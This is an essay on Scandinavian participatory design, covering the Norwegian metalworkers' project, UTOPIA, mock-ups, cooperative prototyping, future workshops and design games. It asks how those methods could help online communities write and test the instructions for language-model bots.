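# Scandinavian participatory design as a model for specifying the behaviour of AI bots

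## What is Scandinavian participatory design, and what does it mean to specify a bot's behaviour?

Scandinavian participatory design is a way of developing computer systems in which future users help decide what a system does. It began with a Norwegian trade union in 1970, and unions and researchers in Norway, Sweden and Denmark continued it together over the next two decades. Participatory design in general means design with users. The Scandinavian tradition added the political aim of workplace democracy, and its founders openly took the workers' side. Software companies have since adopted many of its techniques, often without the politics.

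Scandinavian participatory design dealt with how people who are not programmers can decide what a computer system should do. The same problem now arises in the many online communities, from hobby forums to large chat servers, that have bots, which are automated participants that post alongside the human members. Where a large language model supplies the bot's replies, members can set its behaviour by writing instructions in ordinary language. This removes one obstacle that the Scandinavian projects spent years working around. Members still have to agree on what they want and foresee what their instructions will lead to, and participatory designers have long experience with both. How much of that experience applies to bots depends on the unusual conditions in which the unions and researchers gained it.

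### The Nordic setting

Pelle Ehn, a researcher on two of the main projects, describes in *Scandinavian Design* a region with a well-educated workforce, high union membership, national wage bargaining, and social democratic parties that governed for long periods in close alliance with the union federations. Law and central agreements regulated most dealings between unions and employers. The federations also viewed new technology favourably because they assumed government would find new work for people who lost their jobs to it. Organised labour in the British and American printing trades mostly resisted computers. The historian Per Lundin recounts in *Designing Democracy* (2011) that the Nordic unions argued workers could keep their occupations if the technology developed on the workers' terms.

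The workplaces were still not harmonious. Ehn traces the labour reforms of the 1970s to a wildcat strike by iron miners in northern Sweden. The most important result, in his view, was the Government of Sweden's *Employment (Co-Determination in the Workplace) Act* (1976). Under the Act, an employer must open negotiations with the union before deciding on any significant change in the business or in union members' working conditions (section 11). The union can also demand talks on other decisions that concern a member (section 12), see the documents the employer relies on in negotiation (section 18), and inspect books and accounts as far as its members' common interests require (section 19). Section 32 also allows the two sides to agree that employee representatives, or a joint body, will make decisions otherwise left to the employer.

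Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, called the Act the country's greatest reform since universal suffrage, but many union members came to be disappointed by it. If negotiations fail and no special agreement exists, the employer decides alone. Ehn points out that employers could also dispute what counted as a major change and whether they had to disclose early plans for a computer system. This has changed little since. Verksamt's *Trade unions and the Co-Determination in the workplace Act*, official guidance for Swedish businesses, states that employers must negotiate but make the final decision. Co-determination in this sense gives unions the right to hear of plans, to argue before the decision and sometimes to delay it, but not to veto it.

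Even so, it had a direct effect on design. The design historian Maria Göransdotter (2024) explains that the law obliged the parties to negotiate such changes, so unions, managers and computer developers had to discuss how new systems should work. Unions that knew nothing about computers could not do this well, so they looked for researchers with that knowledge.

### From the metalworkers to the data agreements

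The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union (NJMF) began seeking its own knowledge of new technology before any such law existed. Its shop-floor branches were encountering numerically controlled machines in the late 1960s and did not know what to make of them. At its 1970 congress, the union resolved to oppose systems that treat people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor", and to carry out its own studies where management would not cooperate. Elgsaas and Hegna (2009) describe what followed in *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions*. Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped create the programming language Simula and had lectured at the union movement's school since 1967, proposed that NJMF apply for public research money, with the stated purpose of building knowledge "at least equal to that which is available to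 the employers". The industry's employers' association tried to move the project from Nygaard's institute, which it thought too radical, to one it trusted more. The union leadership refused, and work began in January 1971. According to Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, this was the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without the employers taking part.

Under the first, conventional plan, researchers would study planning and control systems, survey the union's goals and draw up demands, while local branches served as reference groups. But the union representatives could not see what to do with the material, and Nygaard feared that the reports would sit unread on shop stewards' shelves. In the autumn of 1971 the steering committee therefore redefined a result as an action by the union, at national or local level, that gave members more influence over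 data processing at their workplace, so a report counted only to the extent that it led to such actions.

The roles changed as well. Ehn describes how union members at four plants formed investigation groups and chose their own topics, with support from the researchers. Each group started from a practical problem that every worker knew and looked for new knowledge as it was needed. The groups met for two to three hours at least twice a week. Between meetings, members drafted proposals, discussed them with workmates and took courses. They evaluated a new control system at an arms factory in Kongsberg and assessed the planning of a new production building at a bicycle factory in Sandnes. By the time the project ended in the spring of 1973, about 120 people had helped to produce its eight reports. Unlike an evening spent editing a bot's instructions, this process gave members many hours to learn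 before they asked for anything in particular.

The best-known outcome was a new kind of contract, the data agreement. The first came in 1974 at Viking-Askim, a company outside the project that wanted a computer system to control its production of car tyres. The local union asked Nygaard for help negotiating with management, and won the right to receive information and to take part in designing, introducing and using the system. In April 1975, the union federation and the employers' federation made a national agreement. It required management to inform shop stewards, "in a language that can be understood by nonspecialists", before putting decisions into effect, and to give them access to all hardware and software documentation. It also created the data shop steward, a workers' representative with special responsibility for computer systems.

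Later versions of the agreement were more detailed. LO and N.A.F.'s *Basic Agreement of 1982* (1982), between the same two federations, requires companies to train these representatives and normally to pay for outside experts if management agrees to their use. It also requires companies to define clearly what a computer system is for, and to discuss any other use with the shop stewards first. Norway's Working Environment Act of 1977 extended a right to help design planning and control systems to workers in all enterprises. Elgsaas and Hegna see both the national agreement and this clause of the Act as direct results of the NJMF project. Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee, so this is an insider's view, but the dates and the overlap in the people involved are consistent with it.

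These rights are still in use. *Hovedavtale NHO NITO 2026 2029*, the current basic agreement between the Norwegian employers' organisation NHO and the engineers' union NITO, requires employees and the company to develop the company's technological environment together. In *KI og medbestemmelse* (2026), NTL Forsvar, a union in the Norwegian defence sector, advises its shop stewards to make AI a standing item in meetings with the employer, ask which written rules govern it, and request joint training for managers and representatives.

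### UTOPIA and the two aims

NJMF and its successors, among them the Swedish DEMOS project, had shown that a union could influence how a system was introduced into a workplace. But by the end of the 1970s the researchers had found that the systems on the market already had employers' assumptions built in, and often left little to negotiate. The next step was for a union to design its own technology.

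UTOPIA, which began in 1981, was that attempt. The name is a Scandinavian acronym for training, technology and products seen from the standpoint of the quality of work. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started the project with Swedish and Danish researchers when computers were about to replace manual page make-up and image processing at newspapers. About fifteen people took part. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues recalled in *Co-operative Design* (2000) that five of them were members of the graphic workers' union, four in Stockholm and one in Aarhus. These five represented a much larger membership, which Bødker and colleagues put at about 50,000 for the union and Lundin at some 120,000 for all the unions involved. Even in its best-known case, then, the tradition worked with a few representatives backed by an organisation.

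The participants set up a laboratory where they could work as though the new equipment already existed. They spent much of their time on what they called mutual learning, in which the designers learned the graphic workers' trade and the graphic workers learned what computers could and could not do. Written system descriptions were of limited help, and Ehn reports that things improved sharply once the workers could lay out pages on mock-ups, which were non-working stand-ins for the future tools.

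As a product, UTOPIA had modest success. The Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* ran a pilot installation of the image system, but the supplier ran short of capital and sold the rights. Bødker and colleagues consider the main results to be the methods and the knowledge the union gained. In 1983 the project published requirements for new technology, which unions then used in local bargaining. Lundin mentions an observer who found in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations far better than their British and American counterparts. The general strength of the Nordic unions is a likelier cause of this than UTOPIA, which had only fifteen people.

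Scandinavian participatory design has had two aims. One is democracy at work, which means giving employees power over the technology that shapes their jobs. The other is better tools for skilled people, on the reasoning that those who know a craft will notice what an outside expert misses. Ehn thinks the two belong together, since workers would have good reason to distrust a scheme that used their knowledge but gave them no influence. He also insists that participation in design is not enough for democracy unless local unions play an active part and build up knowledge independently of management.

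Still, these aims don't always go together. Looking back in 2000, Bødker and colleagues admitted that they had become "more of designers than of politicians". Göransdotter points out that UTOPIA's tools were for experts, and that the union's strategy in effect kept unskilled workers out of the trade. A project can be democratic towards its participants and still work against people outside it. The same could happen when the regulars of an online community write rules for everyone who visits.

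UTOPIA also benefited from its funding and from who owned its partners. State bodies funded it, the state owned the computer supplier, and the cooperating newspapers were a social democratic daily and one owned by its staff. Lundin doubts that the project would have happened without this support. Ehn himself wrote that, even in Scandinavia, ordinary business did not offer the conditions such a process needed.

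### What a community does when it specifies a bot

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numerical settings until it is good at estimating which word, or piece of a word, comes next. To produce a reply, the program computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The company that trains the model (the model provider) gives it further training so that it gives useful answers and stays within limits the company sets.

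A prompt is a set of plain-language instructions for the model. When someone posts in the community, a small, ordinary program sends the prompt and the recent conversation to the model, then posts the model's reply. The prompt is one kind of behaviour specification, which is anything that states how a bot should act. A specification can also be a set of rules, a collection of examples that members have judged, or a mixture of these.

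The same prompt can produce different replies for several reasons. The program usually picks the next word partly by chance. For example, after the words "I think you both", the model might give "have" a probability of 50%, "make" 30% and "need" 20%. Over many runs all three will appear, and the rest of the sentence will differ depending on which was picked. An operator can set the program to always pick the most likely word, which removes most of this variation, though small numerical differences between runs can still change the result when two words are almost equally likely. The conversation around a message also varies, and a slight change of wording can alter the reply. Finally, the provider may replace the model with a newer version, which can change the bot's behaviour even if the prompt stays the same.

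For these reasons members find out how a bot behaves by trying it. An older kind of bot might delete every message that contains a word on a fixed list, and anyone who can read its code knows in advance what it will do. The code around a language model contains no such rule. What the model has learned is stored in billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. The prompt is readable, but it is a request, and its effect depends on the model. Testing also has limits. If a bot goes wrong in one out of twenty replies to a certain kind of message, ten separate trials will all look fine about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6).

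A short instruction leaves a lot open. Suppose a cycling forum gives its bot the rule "calm heated arguments", and three cases come up in the same week. In the first, an experienced mechanic answers a newcomer's advice on brakes with "That is dangerous nonsense and someone will get hurt." In the second, two old friends insult each other's bicycles in capital letters, as they do every Friday. In the third, a user writes, "This is the fourth time I have asked you to stop posting photos of me."

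Members who all voted for the rule could still disagree about each of these cases. Some will want the mechanic to soften his tone, while others will say a safety warning should be blunt. The friends are loud but nobody is upset, unless a new member reads the exchange and concludes that the forum is hostile. The person in the photographs is angry with good reason, and a soothing reply from the bot would treat the complaint as the problem. It is also unclear whether the bot should calm people with a public remark, a private note, or a message to the human moderators.

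The members do not yet know what they want or what the bot will do, and these two uncertainties are easy to confuse. Suppose they add the instruction "leave friendly banter alone". They have agreed on a rule, but they still have to check whether the model can distinguish banter from bullying in their forum, and its answers may reveal that the members also disagree about the difference. In practice, they judge such cases by reading them on a screen. Some research tools, including Botender, also use a language model to write the cases.

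### What the union projects could count on

In *Participatory Design*, Kuhn and Winograd (1996) describe four measures of participation proposed by Tom Erickson of Apple: how directly users deal with the designers, how long they stay involved, how much of the system they may discuss, and how much control they have over decisions. Kuhn and Winograd place the early Scandinavian projects at the high end of all four. A project can also score high on one measure and low on another. For example, a community that writes its own prompt may have full control over the wording but no contact with the people who built the model.

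The measures also leave out co-presence, which the union projects could take for granted. Co-presence means being in the same place at the same time, able to see, point at and handle the same things. It helped with the design work and probably with the politics. Ehn draws on the Norwegian sociologist Sverre Lysgaard, who held that workers' solidarity grows from physical closeness at the workplace, similar conditions and a shared understanding of their problems. Members of an online community may share an interest without being physically close.

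The table lists the conditions most likely to differ, though communities vary. A chat server for a local sports club may have several of these conditions that a large public forum lacks.

| Condition | Union projects | Online community with a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Known users | Employees of particular workplaces, with a union to represent them | Often pseudonymous accounts; people come and go, and many read without posting |
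| A shared workplace | People met regularly, on the shop floor or in a laboratory | Members write from different places and at different hours |
| Designers at the table | Researchers worked beside the users and learned their trade | The model's developers are absent; a moderator or volunteer usually writes the prompt |
| Something to handle | Mock-ups and simulated equipment on which people could do their own work | Text on a screen: a prompt, a situation and a sample reply |
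| A right to negotiate | From the mid-1970s, agreements and laws obliged employers to inform and consult, though employers usually kept the final decision | Usually none against the platform or the model provider, either of which can change its terms |

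## How do its workshops, mock-ups and design games work?

UTOPIA's designers started with the methods they already knew. They interviewed the graphic workers and drew up system descriptions from their answers. These are documents and diagrams showing what tasks people do and what information passes between them. In an ordinary software project, the client checks these descriptions and programmers build from them.

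Ehn uses the example of making up a newspaper page to explain why the descriptions helped so little in UTOPIA. At the time, making up a page meant cutting out pieces of text and pasting them onto a sheet. A typographer could explain that you pick up the body text with the knife, place it at the bottom of its area, adjust it to a line and then fetch the headline. A designer who wrote this down knew the order of the steps, but not how a skilled person handles the knife or what makes a page look good. The typographers had to demonstrate the knife work, and they could explain good layout only with examples of good and bad pages.

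Ehn (1992) reports in *Setting the Stage for Design as Action* that designers and workers then visited plants and trade shows together, spent much more time on mutual learning, modelled software on traditional hand tools, and began to use mock-ups and games. Communication improved, but because several things changed in the same project, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the mock-ups.

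### Mock-ups

A mock-up session in UTOPIA needed a typographer, some designers and a piece of real work. According to Bødker and colleagues, the laboratory had wooden mice, paper menus, and sequences of colour slides that represented what happened at each step of a job. The designers also pasted these picture sequences on the walls.

The typographer sat down at the mock workstation and made up a page. As he worked, he could say that the screen should be bigger, because page make-up requires a view of the full two-page spread. He could crop a picture to show the designers what he meant by cropping, and tell them which ways of designing the tool gave him a well-balanced page and which didn't. The designers could also use the mock-up to show him technical limits. Large, sharp displays were very expensive, for example, and instead of explaining this they could build the limit into the mock-up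 and let him find out how it affected his work. The requirements that came out of these sessions were based on attempts to do the job.

The best-known mock-up was an empty cardboard box with "desktop laser printer" written on top. In 1982, such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories. The typographers had never heard of them, so they could not have proposed one, and a cheap one seemed unreal to them. Ehn thought designers were responsible for knowing what was coming and presenting it in a form the typographers could try out before anyone invested much time or money. The box reminded the typographers of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, and they could discuss how their work would change with an improved one on the desk. The designers needed them to explain what the printer would be good for.

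Objects like these also helped win over people who had no part in the design work. In 1982, the board of the Swedish graphic workers' union was deciding whether to continue with UTOPIA. The chairman was very sceptical, and many of those present had found earlier scenarios of the future abstract. Ehn passed the wooden mice round the table, and the board approved further work by acclamation. This is Ehn's own recollection, and it suggests a risk, since the board members found the mice convincing without having tested anything.

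Brandt (2007), in *How tangible mock-ups support design collaboration*, found that mock-ups with few details led people to raise different issues, while a very detailed one led to a narrower and more focused discussion. This suggests starting with a crude mock-up and adding detail once the group knows what it disagrees about. Crude mock-ups also help when a session stalls, because anyone can change a piece of paper in a minute.

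### Cooperative prototyping

People need a program that at least partly works, rather than a paper screen, to see what happens when someone searches for a document and fails to find it. In *Prototyping Revisited* (1987), Bødker argued that users can take an active part in design only if the design process lets them experience the situation in which they will use the system. She and Kaj Grønbæk, a fellow computer scientist at Aarhus, developed cooperative prototyping, in which users try an early version on their own tasks and the designers change it with them during the session. They call it a breakdown when something goes wrong and a person's attention shifts, for example from the case at hand to the program.

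Bødker and Grønbæk first tried cooperative prototyping with dental assistants, who tested a patient record system with a picture of the teeth on the screen. *Cooperative Prototyping Experiments* (Bødker and Grønbæk, 1989) reports that when the assistants ran into trouble, the designers could make a number of changes on the spot, as long as these only required moving things around on the screen. When a change went beyond what the tool allowed, the session broke down.

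*Cooperative Prototyping* (Bødker and Grønbæk, 1990) describes in more detail a second project, in the technical department of a Danish local authority, where architects, engineers and draftspeople dealt with town planning and environmental control. The researchers interviewed 15 of the staff, who then chose five colleagues to take part in two workshops. The designers used the results to build prototypes, which they revised over several half-day sessions. Each of the five then spent an hour trying a combined prototype on a task from his or her own job. Typically one designer sat next to the mouse while another monitored the session, which was recorded on video.

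One caseworker, B, was checking a property for hidden oil tanks. As she entered a request to the owner, she remarked that staff had to remember all such requests themselves and that a list would help. The designer switched the program into a design mode, rearranged the screen and added fields for the request's deadline and description. B then tried to enter her request again with the new fields. They agreed to prepare a monthly list of reminders for a later session, and to ask a colleague, D, how he handled his requests, because B did not know.

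D found a different kind of problem: the designers had misunderstood his job. The prototype's form for inspection visits had room for only one request to the company, but he usually made several, for instance about the chimney or the heating, and noted them in the margin of his paper form. He spent part of the session teaching the designers about his work. Bødker and Grønbæk later thought they might have done better to set the prototype aside and use a whiteboard, because designers who investigate current work at the screen may change the program before they understand the job.

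Users learned nothing from some breakdowns. In one session, a report function failed three times and then crashed the program. The caseworker was interested and active at first, but became more and more passive as the designer tried to repair it. The designers eventually gave up and moved on to another part of the prototype. Their impatience could also disrupt a session. One man was carefully typing and correcting a text when they interrupted him to get him to try more interesting features.

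Bødker and Grønbæk conclude that designers should prepare for breakdowns rather than try to avoid them. They should agree beforehand on when to stop fixing a fault and what to do when time runs short, and keep a whiteboard, paper mock-ups and a few other programs within reach. One such program had helped Bødker and Grønbæk when a caseworker complained that it was hard to trace an issue through the long-term plans. One designer drew a set of linked documents on the blackboard, and another opened a hypertext program (one in which readers click on links to move between texts) that happened to be on the computer. A caseworker followed some links, and at the next session the staff had a linked version of the plans to try.

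The researchers wanted the caseworkers to use the prototype as they would in real work, but only one or two of the five began their tasks this way. The dental assistants had needed little material because much of their work was entering data, which filled the system as they went along. The caseworkers needed several hundred pages of existing plans, and the prototype contained only a small sample. Any work that relies on many earlier records will be hard to simulate for the same reason.

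The caseworkers made up for some of this by pretending. When one of them noticed that two pieces of text were in each other's places, they said "let's just pretend that it was swapped" and carried on. Bødker and Grønbæk came to see the sessions as a kind of play, in which people act out some scenes and skip others.

### Future workshops

A prototype session begins with something that designers have already made, so people need an earlier occasion to decide what is worth making. For this, Scandinavian designers adopted the future workshop, a format that the writer Robert Jungk and his colleague Norbert Müllert had devised for citizens' groups. It needs a group small enough for everyone to speak, a facilitator or two, and large sheets of paper on the wall. The work then proceeds in three phases:

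1. Criticism. Participants say what is wrong with the present situation. Each speaks briefly, often for no more than half a minute, and the facilitator writes a few words on the wall. Nobody replies or defends the current arrangements. The group then sorts the complaints and picks the most important.
2. Fantasy. Participants turn the complaints into their opposites and build on them. They assume that money, law and technology are no obstacle, and nobody may reject an idea as unrealistic.
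3. Realisation. The group brings the constraints back in. It works out which parts of the fantasies it could achieve and what stands in the way, and agrees on who will do what next.

The ban on replies matters most for people who aren't used to meetings or who have to work with the person they are criticising. If the fantasy phase stalls, the facilitator can pick another complaint from the wall and ask for its opposite, or suggest a metaphor. Library staff, for example, might think of their library first as a warehouse and then as a meeting place.

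The Danish local authority held its future workshop before the designers built any prototypes. In the first meeting, the five caseworkers went through the criticism and fantasy phases, each focusing on a central task from their own daily work. The designers then proposed several problem areas to narrow the discussion. The caseworkers chose one and made their ideas for it more specific in the second meeting.

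Facilitators also have to decide whom to invite. *Creating Conditions for Participation* (Bødker, 1996) describes a project at the Aarhus office of the Danish National Labour Inspection Service, where the future workshop was open to all staff except managers. Ten people from the office and six researchers then held a three-day seminar, where they played an organisational game and worked with mock-ups and prototypes. The researchers later installed the prototypes in the office for two days. The workshops led to a detailed proposal, which the researchers wrote on the office's behalf, to replace its terminals with networked workstations. Headquarters, which still controlled equipment purchases, then decided to buy PCs for the office, and the researchers nearly abandoned the project because they could no longer do the prototyping they had planned.

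### Design games

According to Ehn, most users in the Scandinavian projects found design work boring, and some stopped taking part. He cites the management theorist Russell Ackoff, who held that participation succeeds only if it makes a difference to the participants, its results are likely to be carried out, and it is fun. Ehn, Mölleryd and Sjögren (1990) also complained in *Playing in Reality* that system descriptions dealt only superficially with what mattered most to users, such as the skills a job requires and who does which part of it. As an alternative, they built an organisational game, which staff at Sweden's national board for consumer policies played in 1988.

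The game needs a board that represents the workplace. In *Participatory Analysis of Flexibility*, Kjær and Madsen (1994) describe making a similar one for a Danish hospital's radiology department, which was moving from film to digital images. They adapted Ehn and Sjögren's earlier Layout Kit, but replaced its blank poster with the department's floor plan, enlarged to seven feet by four. They attached miniature photographs of the equipment with glue that let people move them. Sticky notes represented tasks and the professions that performed them, other notes represented data that staff entered into computers, and coloured tape represented the computer networks.

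The researchers prepared a first draft of the map from earlier interviews and workshops to avoid wasting the staff's time. The chief radiologist, the head nurse, the chief secretary and a radiographer who was the expert user of the new system then went through it, adding, changing and removing pieces. The aim was to map the normal routine, but the map also prompted them to discuss variations and unexpected situations, and to question what was normal. Three of the four were managers, so ordinary secretaries and nurses might have named other exceptions.

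The organisational game adds roles and events to such a board. A group can play it as follows:

1. The players lay out the workplace on the board and negotiate until all of them accept the layout.
2. Each player takes a professional role and states what that person wants from the job and what the organisation requires.
3. One player draws a situation card and reads it aloud. The card describes a specific event in which the usual routine breaks down.
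4. The player whose role the event concerns says what he or she would do. This is called a commitment.
5. The other players discuss what would have to be in place first, such as training, equipment or authority. Someone writes down the commitment and its conditions.
6. Another player draws a card. When no cards remain, the group turns its notes into an action plan to negotiate with the rest of the organisation.

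The game has no winner. Suppose the radiology staff draw a card that reads: "A ward needs last week's X-ray at once, but the film is on loan to another hospital." The player in the secretary's role commits to keeping a register of loans. A radiographer objects that the night staff lend out films too. The players must then settle whether the night staff will have access to the register and who will show them how to use it. The group learns mostly from arguing about the secretary's answer.

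Kjær and Madsen also used an organisational game, and found the situation cards very successful at bringing out exceptional cases. This is their own assessment, and they did not compare the game with another method. If play stalls, the facilitator can move on to a new card or let the group change a rule. Ehn thinks designers should be skilled at helping groups do this, since in some games the players make up some of the rules as they go.

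Eva Brandt, a Danish design researcher, later treated games as a general way to organise participation. *Designing exploratory design games* starts from the premise that people with different skills and interests find it hard to work together without some framework. It compares games to show designers what is possible when they create their own. In *Formatting Design Dialogues*, Brandt, Messeter and Binder look especially at board games. In one, the User Game, players tell stories about possible users by combining short video clips from field studies with single-word cards. A player who places a card has to explain the choice to the others, who can build on the story or dispute it.

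Design researchers have often argued that games put players on a more equal footing. In *Taking design games seriously*, researchers who had made this argument themselves take a more critical view in a detailed study of UrbanTransition, one of their recent games. They describe how power relations during play involve both the players and the game materials. Turn-taking gives everyone a chance to speak, but whoever writes the cards has a large say in which problems the players discuss.

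### Scenarios written by people

A situation card is a very short scenario, which is a story about particular people using a system in particular circumstances. John Carroll, an American researcher in human-computer interaction, built a design method around such stories. His scenarios have a setting, people with goals, and a sequence of events, so readers can ask at each point whether things would happen that way. Morten Kyng, one of UTOPIA's researchers, based scenarios on the users' current work. Designers first described situations from that work, then wrote how a new system might change them, and took the texts to workshops along with mock-ups or prototypes. Bødker recommended writing two versions of the same story, one in which the new system brings only benefits and one in which it brings only trouble, because people find it easier to react to an exaggeration.

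People can read, discuss or act out the same story. UTOPIA combined role-played scenarios with crude mock-ups, which according to Kuhn and Winograd gave workers a feel for what their jobs might be like with the new technology. Acting takes longer than reading, but the actor has to decide what to do next, which can expose gaps that readers miss in a well-told story.

In D's session at the local authority, for example, his scenario was a single line about collecting information before an inspection visit to a company. The designer asked him to show where he would start. D opened the file of environmental approvals and looked for the details of the heating and chimney, but they weren't there. The designer pointed out that they were in the reports on earlier visits. D replied that staff needed them in both places, because some companies had an approval but had not yet been formally inspected.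 The scenario didn't include this exception, and D mentioned it only because he had looked for the details in the wrong file.

In all these projects, people wrote the scenarios, usually from interviews, observation or the participants' own experience. At the radiology department, Kjær and Madsen also held a storytelling workshop where staff talked about exceptions to the standard procedures. Someone in the room therefore usually knew whether an event could happen, and could correct the story if it was wrong.

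### What each step requires

Teaching material from the University of Oslo (2013), which follows Brandt and others, divides participatory techniques into telling, making and enacting. Most sessions mix the three, so individual steps are easier to sort than whole methods. Some of them require bodies, objects or simultaneous talk:

- Making up a page on a mock-up, because the typographer shows his skill by doing the work.
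- Moving pieces on a map of the workplace, because the others have to see the move and respond to it. A shared screen might do if everyone looks at it at the same time.
- Changing a prototype while the user waits to try it again. The user and the designer have to be available at the same moment, though not necessarily in the same room.
- Negotiating the conditions of a commitment, because each offer depends on the previous answer.

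For others, a concrete example and a person's judgment are enough:

- Saying which of two finished pages has the better layout.
- Noticing that a form has room for one request when an inspection usually leads to several.
- Reading a situation card and saying what the person in it should do.
- Recognising whether a story describes something that could happen at one's own workplace.

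## What does the tradition predict about users who specify a system's behaviour?

A typographer may see at once which of two pages is better laid out without being able to state the rule behind that choice. The second half of Ehn's *Scandinavian Design* is about this kind of knowledge and how designers can work with it.

He had begun with the ordinary view that a description is a picture of reality. Because people at a workplace have different interests, he thought designers should collect descriptions from several standpoints to get a truer picture. When UTOPIA's system descriptions proved to be of little use, he began to doubt that descriptions work as pictures at all, and found a different account in Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy.

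### Following a rule without being able to state it

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from the way people use them in shared activities, which he called language-games. He had earlier argued that sentences picture facts. In one of his examples, a builder calls out "slab", and his assistant understands the word if he brings the right stone, whether or not he can define it. Ehn makes the same point about chairmaking. A designer can list the chairmaker's draw-knife, trying plane and bow-saw, but the names help in designing a new tool only if the designer also understands the work.

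Rules raise the same difficulty. Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and thinks he is carrying on as before. The teacher can explain the rule in other words, but the pupil may misunderstand those too. Most people don't need endless explanations, because they have had similar training and apply the rule in the same way. Ehn concludes that knowing a rule usually means being able to tell whether someone has done something correctly, including in cases nobody listed beforehand.

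He also takes from Wittgenstein the idea that people who communicate must agree in their judgments as well as in their definitions. The members of the cycling forum could all accept the same definition of a heated argument and still disagree about whether the two old friends were having one.

Some kinds of knowledge are easier to put into words than others. Wittgenstein compares knowing the height of Mont Blanc, how people use the word "game", and how a clarinet sounds. Anyone who knows the height can state it. Most people can explain "game" only by giving examples, and a person who knows the sound of a clarinet may only be able to recognise it. For Ehn, the order of steps in making up a page was like the height of the mountain, while good layout was like the sound of the clarinet. A community probably wants some things from a bot that are easy to state in full, such as "reply in Danish"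 and "never post links to shops", and others that are much harder to state, such as the right tone and timing and the difference between banter and bullying. Ehn's argument applies mainly to the harder ones.

Ehn thinks descriptions work as reminders and paradigm cases rather than as pictures. Reminders bring earlier experiences to mind, and paradigm cases are typical examples that people compare new cases with. UTOPIA's cardboard printer worked as a reminder even though it did not describe a laser printer accurately. Similarly, "calm heated arguments" may be a good instruction among people who remember the forum's past arguments. But it cannot remind a language model of those arguments unless someone supplies a record of them.

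Ehn goes further, claiming that practical understanding cannot be formally described at all. UTOPIA does not establish this, because it shows only that one group of designers got little out of interviews and diagrams. A more skilful group might have got more.

### The parallel with common law

Ehn finds support in Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who introduced the term tacit knowledge for what people can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi pointed to the common law, in which judges follow earlier decisions. Few institutions have faced more pressure to spell out their rules, yet lawyers still argue from past cases. Polanyi thought science also depends on examples, since students learn the art of research partly from the example of a master they trust. Ehn asks why trades that have faced far less pressure to write down their rules should depend on examples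 any less.

The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called it a merit of the common law that it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards".

Suppose the cycling forum's moderators decide to allow the mechanic's blunt warning about brakes, and then a newcomer tells someone just as bluntly that an old helmet is a death trap. If the moderators allow this too, their earlier decision was about safety, but if they object because the newcomer has no expertise, it was about who may be blunt. They did not have to settle this in the first case, and perhaps could not have, but with each new case they have to say which features of the old one mattered.

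The legal scholar Frederick Schauer disputes that this is a good way to make rules. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2005), he argues that judges deciding a particular dispute tend to think it more typical than it is, and so make a rule that fits other cases badly. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds his account of the risks very persuasive but thinks his overall verdict on the common law may be too severe. Members of an online community run the same risk. Just after the quarrel over the photographs, they might write a rule that treats every repeated complaint as evidence of harassment, when most repeated complaints on the forum are about late deliveries.

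Courts also publish their reasons, and higher courts can overrule lower ones. If a forum stores its verdicts without the reasons, later members may draw the wrong lesson from those verdicts.

Ehn does not list predictions, but his theory and the experience of the projects support six about people who specify a system's behaviour.

### Rules written in the abstract will miss what members care about

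Both in UTOPIA and at the Danish local authority, designers who interviewed users did not learn some things that the users knew well. Members who write rules for a bot are giving the same kind of account as users interviewed by a designer, even though they write it themselves, so their rules may also leave out things they know well.

To test the prediction, researchers could have members write their rules, then show them situations from their own forum and ask what the bot should do in each. The prediction fails if the rules give the answer the members want in nearly all of these situations. People should apply the rules, because a language model can break a rule that is clear and complete. If the members wrote "never comment on photographs" and the bot comments on one anyway, its mistake doesn't show that they left something out of the rules.

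### Judging concrete cases will bring it out

The evidence for this comes from people, such as the typographer at the mock-up, who could judge a design they could not specify. If the prediction holds for bots, members who judge a series of replies will object to things that none of them had thought to mention beforehand.

Two findings would count against the prediction. Members' judgments might only repeat what they had already written, or the same people might judge the same reply differently a week later, which would suggest that the exercise had produced opinions on the spot instead of bringing out settled ones. To address Schauer's objection, researchers should also wait until members have revised their rules in light of some cases, then try the new rules on ordinary cases that nobody has discussed, to see whether the rules have improved or only fit the examples.

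Researchers would also need a comparison group that spends as much time arguing about the wording of the rules. In *Participatory Design Projects*, Clement, Griffiths and van den Besselaar (1992) asked researchers from ten projects, most from the 1980s, how the projects had turned out. Several replied that no particular technique had been decisive, and that a strong political focus on participation, communication and learning had mattered more. If they are right, a good discussion of any kind might work as well as a set of cases.

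### The exercise must resemble what participants already do

Ehn uses Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance to explain how people can join in design work they have never done before. Wittgenstein noticed that no single feature is common to everything people call a game, though chess resembles draughts in some ways and football in others. A typographer knows how to make up a page on a mock-up because the task resembles his ordinary job, whereas a data-flow diagram resembles nothing he does.

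Ehn thinks designers and users can understand a design session differently, provided it makes some sense to everyone. Wittgenstein gives a similar example, in which children who had never heard of trains could learn to play at trains from other children.

This is encouraging for online communities. Regular members spend much of their time reading messages and deciding whether someone has gone too far, so judging a bot's reply on a screen is close to what they already do. A typographer reading about page make-up didn't have this advantage. The exercise would be less familiar to people who read the forum but never post or moderate.

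If strangers working from a short summary of the forum found as many real problems as its regulars did, that would count against the prediction. So would members doing as well with an unfamiliar format, such as drawing a flow chart of the bot's decisions, as with a familiar one.

### Users and designers must teach each other

For Ehn, mutual learning means that users take part in design and designers take part in the users' work. He thinks the second may be more important, because designers cannot otherwise learn what users can do but not describe.

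Users may also underrate what they know. Finn Kensing, who worked with Danish unions, observed that many workers believed they knew nothing about technology and had to get all their information from management. He thought this belief paralysed them, and that it was at least as important to collect the knowledge they had gained from their own jobs.

Ehn adds that genuine participation requires a shared form of life, meaning a common social and cultural background and a common language. He assumed that designers and workers could create one, but called this "a democratic hope rather than a reflection on current political conditions".

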